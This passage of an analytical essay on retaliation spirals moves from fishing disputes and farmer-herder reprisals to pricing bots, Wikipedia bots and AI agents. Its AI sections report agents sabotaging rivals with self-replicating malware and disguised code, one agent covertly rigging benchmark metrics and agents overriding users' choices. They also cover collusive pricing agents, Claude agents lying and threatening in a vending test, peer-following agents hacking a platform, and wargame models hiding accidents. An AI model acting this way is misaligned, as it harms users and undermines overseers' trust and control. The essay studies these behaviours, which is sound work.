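The disputes between Iceland and Britain over fishing rights grew rougher for years without becoming a war. In 1952 Iceland extended its fishing limit to four nautical miles from its coast. In response, the British fishing industry barred Icelandic boats from landing fish in British ports. In September 1958 Iceland extended the limit to 12 miles, and the Royal Navy escorted British trawlers inside it. Collisions and warning shots followed. In 1961 Britain accepted the 12-mile limit in return for restricted fishing rights for British boats in the outer part of the zone for three years.

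On 1 September 1972 Iceland extended its fishing limit to 50 miles. Four days later, an Icelandic patrol ship used a new weapon, a hooked cutter about two metres long that it towed across the steel cables of a trawler's net. Cutting the cables made the trawler lose its net and catch but didn't endanger the ship. In May 1973, after months of net cutting, the British trawlers withdrew, then came back two days later with frigates. Patrol ships and frigates collided repeatedly, and an Icelandic engineer was electrocuted while repairing the damage. That November, Britain agreed to catch no more than 130,000 tonnes a year for two years.

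Iceland announced a 200-mile limit in 1975, and the roughest dispute began when the two-year agreement expired. Icelandic patrol ships cut British nets, British frigates tried to block them, and each side accused the other of ramming. The patrol ship *Baldur*, a converted trawler with a sharp stern, put three frigates out of action. Iceland broke off diplomatic relations in February 1976 and threatened to leave NATO. In May, the frigate *Falmouth* rammed the patrol ship *Týr*, badly damaging both vessels. The settlement on 1 June allowed 24 British trawlers at a time into the zone for six months, after which Britain lost its right to fish there. In January 1977, Britain extended its own fishing limit to 200 miles.

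Iceland extended its fishing limits three- or fourfold each time, but not in reply to British attacks. It depended on fish for most of its exports and wanted control of more of the stock, so the original stakes explain the limits better than the last move does. The collisions look more like retaliation, because Britain sent frigates after Iceland cut trawlers' nets, and the frigates led to more dangerous manoeuvres the next time Iceland tried to cut them.

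Retaliation for the last move doesn't explain why the fighting stayed so limited. The Royal Navy could have sunk Iceland's patrol ships, but that would have meant killing an ally's sailors to protect a catch of fish. Iceland also showed restraint. It tested its net cutter in 1958 but didn't use it against a trawler for 14 years. The sequence of events is consistent with governments weighing the value of the fish against the risks of fighting, but it is equally consistent with fear of losing a NATO base. Unlike the Geneva tariff truce, each of the main settlements dealt with the original dispute by setting who could fish where.

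### Farmers and herders in Nigeria

In Nigeria, farmers and cattle herders compete for land and water, and killings on either side can lead to reprisals. allAfrica's news report *Nigeria* describes a case from August 2025. Suspected vigilantes killed a herder, and the next day armed men killed five farmers in what residents took to be revenge. Measured in deaths, the gain was 5. The suspected vigilantes came from a neighbouring state, so the farmers may well have had nothing to do with the first killing.

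A single case cannot show how large reprisals usually are, especially since journalists are more likely to report five deaths than an injury or a threat. Nationally, killings do not generally seem to multiply at that rate. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, cites a count of 860 deaths from violence between herders and farmers in 2023 and 567 in 2024, a fall of about a third. The violence then surged again in parts of central Nigeria. In Benue state, attackers linked to herders killed more than 150 people in the second quarter of 2025. These totals could reflect local cycles of revenge that grow and then subside, but they could also reflect raids that were not retaliation.

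The label "farmer-herder" can also mislead. *Banditry surpassing farmer-herder crisis in Benue* (Duru, 2026) reports that farmer-herder conflict made up less than 20 per cent of violent incidents in Benue over six months. In the north-west, where violence has displaced more than half a million people, UNIDIR's *Exposure Not Identity* (2025) questions the common account of herders against farmers. If officials record a bandit raid for cattle as a reprisal, the data will overstate how often retaliation occurs.

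A reprisal might be a response to the last killing, to years of stolen cattle and ruined crops, or to a struggle for control of the land. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives from death totals. They would need dated records that identify both sides and connect each attack to an earlier one, as researchers try to do for gang violence.

### Killing predators after losing livestock

People also kill lions, leopards and other predators in revenge for lost livestock. *Unsustainable anthropogenic mortality threatens the long-term viability of lion populations in Mozambique* (2025) counted 426 lions killed by people between 2010 and 2023, an average of about 30 a year, or 2.3 per cent of the population. The count also includes lions killed by poachers, by trophy hunters and in snares set for other animals, so it is an upper limit on revenge killings.

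Annual deaths rose from 9 to 49 over the period, but they had already reached 49 in 2015, so the same total in 2022 is not clear evidence of escalation. Lions also could not drive a spiral by answering each death with a heavier attack on livestock, because they kill cattle for food. Any later losses would reflect hunger and opportunity, so any escalation would have to come from people.

Researchers would have to compare revenge killings with the losses that came before them to learn what determines their size. *Human‐Carnivore Conflicts and Associated Economic Losses* (2026) gives figures for such losses. In villages around a forest in western Ethiopia, 192 people reported losing 2,114 animals to predators between 2019 and 2021, or about 11 each. The animals ranged in value from $10 for poultry to $240 for a mule. A herder who kills a lion after losing one cow may be responding to that attack,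 to three years of accumulated losses, or to the threat to the rest of the herd. Researchers can't tell which from separate totals of livestock and lions killed, but they could from records that link each killing to the same household's earlier losses.

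## Do programs and AI agents fight when they share a system?

Computer programs leave records of a kind that studies of revenge killings usually lack. Each move has an exact time, and researchers can often work out the rule that produced it, or change one move and see what happens next.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In 2011 a biology laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and their prices kept rising, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

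A seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Together, these changes multiplied both prices by about 1.268 a day, so they doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a price takes about seven weeks to rise from $135 to $23,698,655.93, the peak bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April.

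The arithmetic is the same as in a quarrel between two parties with different gains. Profnath always charged slightly less than bordeebook, but the product of the two sellers' multiples was still above 1, so prices kept rising. Profnath could have stopped the rise alone only by undercutting bordeebook by more than 21 per cent.

Eisen thinks each rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. Bordeebook probably didn't own a copy, so it set its price high enough to buy profnath's and resell it at a profit. Neither program checked whether anyone would pay the price, so the book's value didn't affect the prices they set.

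On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.2706 times profnath's price. Bordeebook's program was evidently still following the same rule, so a change on one side was enough to end the climb.

The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) took the story from Eisen's blog, so the daily prices come from a single observer. But a multiple that recurs to six decimal places is hard to explain unless a program set the prices. The sellers weren't retaliating, and only someone who bought the book would have been harmed. The case shows that two rules that each refer to the other's last move can produce the mathematical pattern of a spiral.

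### Bots that undo each other's edits

Many of the edits on Wikipedia come from bots, programs that work without a person approving each step. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often bots *reverted*, or undid, one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010 (*Even good bots fight*, 2017). On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, compared with 3 for humans.

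Bots make far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so their higher total of reverts does not mean that they were more prone to conflict. But pairs of bots were more likely than pairs of humans to take turns reverting each other. A bot typically responded after about a month, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to help could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

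*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the analysis for seven languages and examined what the bots were doing. In one supposed fight, a human editor changed the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that pointed to the old title. Months later, another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the pointer again. This counts as one bot reverting another, although both were doing the same job with the same code.

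About 96 per cent of the 561,936 reverts between bots were routine maintenance of links like these. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other on the same page. Only 1.5 per cent of the reverts were part of exchanges of more than two reverts. After excluding routine work and very slow responses, Geiger and Halfaker found 3,007 reverts that might have been part of a fight, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

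The two studies can both be right about reciprocity. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair's record over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on a single page. Two link-fixing bots that correct each other on different pages would seem to be taking turns in the first count but not in the second. The count by page is more informative for studying retaliation because it shows whether a bot responded to the edit that undid its own.

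A few fights were real. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot shortened whenever it visited. Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The two made 41 such reverts on one page between April 2010 and October 2012, before anyone noticed. In July 2016, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT made 41 reverts on a single page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead web pages to references, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

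These exchanges persisted without growing because each revert undid one edit, much like the moves of two tit-for-tat players after a mistake. But the bots were not retaliating against an opponent. AnomieBOT repaired broken references no matter who had broken them, and the pace of a fight depended on how often the bots ran. Both fights ended when people complained and a developer changed the code.

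Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before they edit articles, and administrators can block any that malfunction. The low rate of fighting there is therefore evidence only about supervised programs. Programs could fight more where nobody checks what they will do before they start.

### Pricing programs that learn to punish

The Amazon and Wikipedia programs followed rules that people had written. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated programs that learned their own rules while repeatedly setting prices for two firms with competing products. Each program could choose from 15 prices and received both firms' prices from the previous period.

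The programs used a method called *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the present and future profit from charging price *a* after the pair of prices *s*. Once it has charged a price and seen the profit, it updates that entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × the best *Q* available next period)

Here *α* is the speed of learning, for example 0.15, and *δ* is the weight on the future, usually 0.95. The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often over time.

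Each product cost 1 to make. Firms that thought only of the current period would both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs usually settled on prices between those two, though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted future profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

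The size of the reply barely depended on the size of the cut. The table shows the average results when both programs had settled at 1.78, with the gain calculated from the cuts.

| Forced price | Size of the forced cut | Other program's cut in reply | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 0.04 | about 0.24 | 6 |
| 1.66 | 0.12 | about 0.24 | 2 |
| 1.58 | 0.20 | about 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 1.43 | 0.35 | about 0.24 | 0.7 |

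A program that matched the last move would have a gain of 1 in every row, but this one responded almost identically to trivial and drastic price cuts. Even a gain of 6 didn't lead to a spiral, because neither program applied it again to the other's next move. After the initial price war, both prices moved closer to their starting levels each period.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as learned punishment. They found that programs with no memory, which cannot punish, charged nearly competitive prices. After small forced cuts, prices also fell below the level of the cut, which they argue would not happen if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

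### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs and found the same response to a price cut in nearly all of them. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which could only help its rival. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price, just as it had when the other program cut first.

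The reason seems to be how the two tables fit together. Two fixed programs that remember only the last pair of prices can be in 225 situations (15 × 15), each of which leads to exactly one next situation. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Prices would therefore return to their high level after any disturbance, friendly or hostile. This weakens the argument from small cuts, since prices also fell steeply when there was no cut to punish.

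Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule could still treat every departure from the usual price as an offence, so they also tested whether the response would deter a clever rival. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, close to the original result. But a rival that had the other program's whole table, and planned a series of moves to exploit it, could raise its profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. The programs kept their prices high because they had stopped experimenting without finding such a strategy.

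The high prices also depended on the particular partner. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs of programs that had learned together averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs and switched off further learning, the average fell to 0.13. They also matched the programs with a partner that would cooperate until betrayed and then punish forever, and 77 per cent of the programs betrayed it within four periods. Punishment rules written by hand fitted easily into the table format, so the format was not the cause.

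These results concern one simple kind of program in one simulated market, and more sophisticated programs may learn to punish more selectively. The simple programs' exchanges look like retaliation, and a one-off price cut does lose money. But to know whether a program is reacting to an attack specifically, researchers also need to see what it does after a friendly move.

### Language models as sellers

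An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input between steps. Many agents run on language models, which can write down their reasons. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises simulations by Fish and colleagues in which such agents kept prices high and often wrote about avoiding a price war. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing that concern. Prices were then significantly higher.

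Concern about retaliation can therefore raise prices, whether or not the rival would retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that researchers had inferred punishment from what agents wrote and from how one firm's price followed its rival's earlier price. Neither method shows directly that a rival would punish a price cut severely enough to make the cut unprofitable.

Sellers can also avoid a price war by agreeing not to start one. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents without a channel avoided a price war by matching their rivals' latest public prices to the penny,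 at their customers' expense.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions make a peaceful outcome harder to find. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite that code in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

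When something keeps interfering with an agent's work, the cause might be a colleague with different instructions, a fault in the system or an attacker. Agents from every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. American leaders similarly took China's 1950 attack in Korea as proof of unremitting hostility.

The agents went from protecting their own work to sabotaging each other's. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. They also disguised hostile code as harmless or as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the result as a turf war fought with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

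Automation made the fight harder to stop. A program that repeatedly shuts down a rival's work keeps attacking after the agent that wrote it has moved on. To make peace, an agent therefore had to remove its own programs, or the others would see no change in its behaviour.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four categories. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out of the system, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, and otherwise it counted as unsettled.

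| Model | How the runs ended | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | mostly by force or not at all | dozens of runs still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | mostly settled | mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | mostly settled, with some truces after a lockout | mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent in a truce, some after a lockout | mostly within two hours |

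The 98 per cent for Mythos 5, about 118 of its 120 runs, measures only how the runs ended, not the damage done before then. In some runs, one agent had already won by locking the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Giving up a victory is good evidence that the agent was willing to settle, but it had still used force before trying to talk.

Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, since they can also take forceful action more quickly. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved most harmfully, which Anthropic attributes to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

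### What ended the fights

When fights ended in agreement, it was usually because some agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. These agents left messages in the shared files or in the notes attached to their changes, apologising for their sabotage and explaining the conflict. They then removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly", referring to a disguised program it had left running.

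This resembles contrite tit for tat, which fails when the players disagree about who started the conflict. These agents presumably disagreed about that when each thought itself the victim. The written messages gave all three the same account of events, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma have no way to exchange accounts.

A truce did not always serve the agents' users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a "bake-off" between versions of the application in each language and keep the one that performed best. In one run, the Rust agent expected to win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for.

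The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. At least two users were going to be disappointed anyway if the application could have only one language. But nobody asked the users, who might have cared more about maintenance or their staff's skills than about speed. The agents that called in a human stopped the fighting just as well and left the choice to the people entitled to make it.

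### How well the experiment fits a spiral

In a pure spiral, both sides could have what they want if they understood each other. Here the goals did conflict, because success for one agent meant failure for the others. The closest historical parallel is the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose growing hostility mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. But misunderstanding still seems to have made the agents' fighting worse. Many of them stopped once they understood each other, although their instructions were still incompatible.

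The experiment also can't show whether each act was a response to the one before it. Anthropic reports that the sabotage grew more aggressive, which is enough for escalation in Pruitt's broad sense. But nobody scored the severity of each act and compared it with the previous one, so the gain can't be calculated. An agent might also have tried harsher methods because its milder ones had failed, regardless of what the others were doing.

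In the few pieces of reasoning that Anthropic published, the agents mostly considered what a move would achieve. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access to the system. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless contest that would leave the application unusable. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its version so that a rival's guard program would leave it alone. Neither agent mentioned matching the damage it had suffered. Anthropic selected these excerpts, so they may not be typical.

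A better test would put one agent against a scripted opponent that always interferes to the same degree. If the agent's sabotage still grew at the same rate, it would be reacting to an obstacle, not to another party's escalation. Researchers could then make the opponent harsher or milder and measure how much the agent's next move changed, much as the forced price rise tested how the pricing programs responded.

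All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which probably affected both how they fought and how they made peace. Copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 copies on another project at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. So if one copy treats interference as an attack, the other two are likely to as well. The others may also be ready to apologise when one of them is.

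The truce rate for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of how mixed groups would behave. If each agent decided independently whether to stand down, each would have to be willing about 99.3 per cent of the time for all three to agree in 98 per cent of runs. If one were replaced by a model that was willing only half the time, the truce rate would fall to about 49 per cent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found something comparable in simulated markets, where pairs of similar agents kept prices high and most differences between agents weakened the collusion. Differences in model size were an exception, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Similar differences might also affect truces, which are another form of coordination, but Anthropic did not test mixed groups.

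Copies can also damage a shared system without retaliating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, and the harm came from all of them choosing the same method.

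The experiment with conflicting instructions was closer to a stress test than to ordinary use, because Anthropic created the conflict deliberately and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design, but gives no details of those cases. The results are good evidence that agents can fight in this way, but they don't show how often agents do so at work or whether models from other companies behave similarly.

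### Training agents to compete

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson suggests that the way companies train agents could make such fights more common. Agents rewarded for beating others might learn to exploit them, seek power over them or fight them. Anderson also warns that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, small mistakes in their instructions could start conflicts even where everyone is supposed to cooperate.

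The main evidence comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

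That is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because Anthropic changed the training it suspected was the cause and saw the expected result. It does not show which of the two kinds of training was responsible, or whether other changes between versions contributed. Most of the behaviour was exploitation rather than retaliation. A firm that cheats its customers is not responding to an attack, although the customers may retaliate.

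The experiment with conflicting instructions can't show whether competitive training makes agents fight. Anthropic compared finished models that differed in many ways, and Mythos 5 reached far more truces than the older models. To isolate the effect, a company would have to train two versions of one model, one with competition and one without, and test both in the same conflict.

Removing all competitive pressure could leave agents easy to exploit. Anderson wants agents that are hard to exploit but still avoid needless fights, which is close to the trade-off Bendor found in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. But an agent that has learned to resist pressure from others may also resist correction from the people in charge of it.

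Training that rewards only cooperation also carries a risk. OpenAI trains some agents to work under another agent's direction, and believes this helped make them too willing to defer to other agents. In July 2026, a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson reports that one of them reasoned it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so.

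## Do language models escalate in repeated games and simulated crises?

In a game, researchers can follow a quarrel step by step because every move has a known place on a scale, whereas Anthropic did not score the severity of its fighting agents' acts. Researchers have tested language models mainly in two kinds of game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model can only cooperate or defect, which is enough to show whether it retaliates and forgives. In a simulated crisis, it can also choose how far to escalate.

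### Retaliation and forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In six of them, models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten hand-written strategies, including tit for tat. In the seventh, most of the players were language models. The table covers three tournaments in which each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. It shows how often a model cooperated again immediately after being exploited (cooperating while its opponent defected).

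| Opponents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hand-written strategies | 3.4% | 15.5% | did not play |
| The same, with a random player put back in each phase | 11.0% | 23.4% | did not play |
| Mostly language models | 9.1% | 47.3% | 62.6% |

Generous tit for tat can safely forgive up to one defection in three. The limit falls to about 26 per cent here because a match may end before a player can retaliate. In the last row, GPT-4o mini and Claude both forgave often enough for an opponent to profit from a single defection. Successful players multiplied between phases, and Claude's numbers rose from four to five even though it forgave more often than GPT-4o mini, whose numbers fell from four to three.

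The second row is the closest these tournaments come to testing whether the models forgive mistakes. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that both models became more forgiving because the random player made the game noisier. This explanation is doubtful, because the first tournament also included random players until they died out, and random players filled six places in each tournament over the five phases. Each tournament ran only once, so the difference could easily come from the mix of other opponents.

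A random player is also a poor model of a partner who makes a mistake. Its moves don't depend on what others do, so forgiving it gains nothing. Against a player that cooperates half the time at random, a constant defector averages 3 points a round and a constant cooperator 1.5.

Newer models forgive less. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them in 38 games, ten of which involved a choice between cooperation and self-interest. Some of the results from those ten games were:

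| Model | Cooperated after the opponent cooperated | Cooperated after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models play much like tit for tat. GPT-5 Mini mostly defects whatever happens. Llama cooperates slightly more often with opponents who have just defected than with those who have just cooperated, which fits no known strategy.

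If each player forgives 4.5 per cent of defections, an accidental defection in the first round of a ten-round game has about a two-thirds chance of setting off retaliation that continues unbroken to the end. This undercuts, for games of that length, Affonso's argument that Claude's small amount of forgiveness prevents a single offence from locking both players into mutual defection. But the forgiveness figures also include games against opponents that always defect, where forgiving would be foolish, so the same models might be more forgiving towards a partner with a good record.

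A model's developer is a poor predictor of its behaviour. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 per cent of defections in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 forgave 4.5 per cent in the other, though they faced different opponents. Within a single study, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

Neither study reversed an occasional move by an otherwise cooperative partner, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber did with people, so neither properly tested whether models forgive errors. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines when four more recent models apologise in a prisoner's dilemma and how their opponents respond, but each of its scenarios stands alone, so it can't show a chain of retaliation either.

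### A crisis game with thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models far more ways to respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

The options came from an updated version of Kahn's ladder. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored each option between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

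On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose what to publicly declare it would do (its signal) and what to actually do (its action). Both sides chose at the same time and learned each other's choices afterwards. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's only half the time.

Claude announced its mild actions accurately in 84 per cent of cases. But when its action scored between 200 and 500, a range that covers nuclear tests, threats and limited strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude in the early turns would therefore have been least prepared when the crisis became dangerous.

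The rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a lead of five points won the game. As in the dollar auction, a player who stayed just below its rival lost ground. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths were not part of the score.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising given that conceding meant losing territory and that models were told in several scenarios that backing down would bring disaster. Still, the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

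### Threats, tactical strikes and strategic war

In the best-known result, 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved nuclear use. That figure is easy to misread because Payne counted every action at or above a certain score as nuclear use. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Highest action reached | What the level adds | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games |
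|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | hints, deployments, tests and threats | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21 |
| 450 or more | limited nuclear strikes on military targets | 86% | 79% | 64% | 20 |
| 850 or more | threats to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 16 |
| 1,000 | all-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% | see below |

Threats to destroy cities rank above limited strikes, so a game with such a threat counts as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before any nuclear strike. If no strike followed in any of those games, nuclear weapons were still fired in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

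An all-out attack happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. The other two came from GPT-5.2 and were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more forceful one, and GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of limited strikes in the other.

Most games included at least one nuclear strike, but strikes were rare as a share of all moves. Of the roughly 650 choices the models made, 28 scored 450 or more and were followed by another turn. That count excludes strikes that ended a game.

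### What was each step a response to?

In Payne's study, opponents stepped down 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear action of any kind, including hints and threats. After actions scoring 450 or more, they stepped down 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, or 14 per cent according to an appendix. These are the closest results to a test Payne did not run, of whether a model's next step depended on the opponent's last action, the model's own forecast or the stakes in the scenario.

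So nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side retreat. But the remaining cases don't distinguish between opponents that stayed at the same level, those that matched the new level and those that went beyond it. Calculating a gain would be difficult even with the full records, because the scores rank the actions without measuring harm. A threat to destroy cities, which kills nobody, scores 850, while a limited nuclear strike scores 450.

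The experiment's design also pushed the models to compare their actions with what they expected the opponent to do. On each turn, a model had to explain why its action was below the level it expected from its opponent, or why it accepted the risk of matching or exceeding that level. Since the models based these forecasts largely on the opponent's earlier moves, a reply to the forecast can look very much like a reply to the last move.

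Payne quotes models giving different kinds of reasons for their moves. In one game, Claude defended a nuclear deployment partly by saying that it "matches their demonstration level", which is a reason based on the opponent's last move. In another, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike by citing the stakes and the future: "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Quotations chosen for their interest can't show which kind of reason was more common.

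The stated stakes cannot fully explain how far the models escalated. In the same scenario, where three allies were watching to see whether the leader would back down, the highest action was 850 when Claude played Gemini, 575 when GPT-5.2 played Claude, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself.

The accidents could help isolate the effect of the last move. Suppose a side chooses a nuclear test and the simulation turns it into a limited strike. The stakes and the side's intentions are the same as if the test had gone ahead, so a harsher reply would be a response to the strike itself. Payne recorded both accidents and replies, but there were only 46 accidents, spread over many levels and situations.

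### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the player with more territory won. Wins in the table exclude games a model played against itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
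| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it reached a score of at least 450 every time there was one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike.

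A hostile final move is attractive because the other side cannot answer it. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. In Payne's game, a deadline also meant that the side behind when time ran out would lose, so that side had less to fear from escalating and more to gain.

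Payne suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to avoid aggressive answers, and that this set a high threshold for violence which a deadline could overcome, but acknowledges that an outsider can't confirm this. A more basic limitation is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without.

Some of those scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear war. In one, the leaders were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they were told that, with the nation's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". A model that then uses nuclear weapons is partly following its briefing. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the briefing.

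### Accidents that nobody admitted

At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation privately notified the model responsible, which could have explained the accident in its next public statement. No model ever did, and some planned to take advantage of the accident instead. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to keep its gains.

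The other side took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. The comparison slightly overstates the models' error, because there were 46 accidents against roughly 270 nuclear actions that an opponent had a chance to answer, so a model that always assumed intent would usually have been right.

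Admitting the accident might not have helped either. A leader who had meant to escalate could claim an accident just as easily, so by Kydd's reasoning the claim would have reassured nobody. Contrite tit for tat would also have worked poorly, because only one side knew about the accident.

### An earlier wargame, and instructions that calmed it

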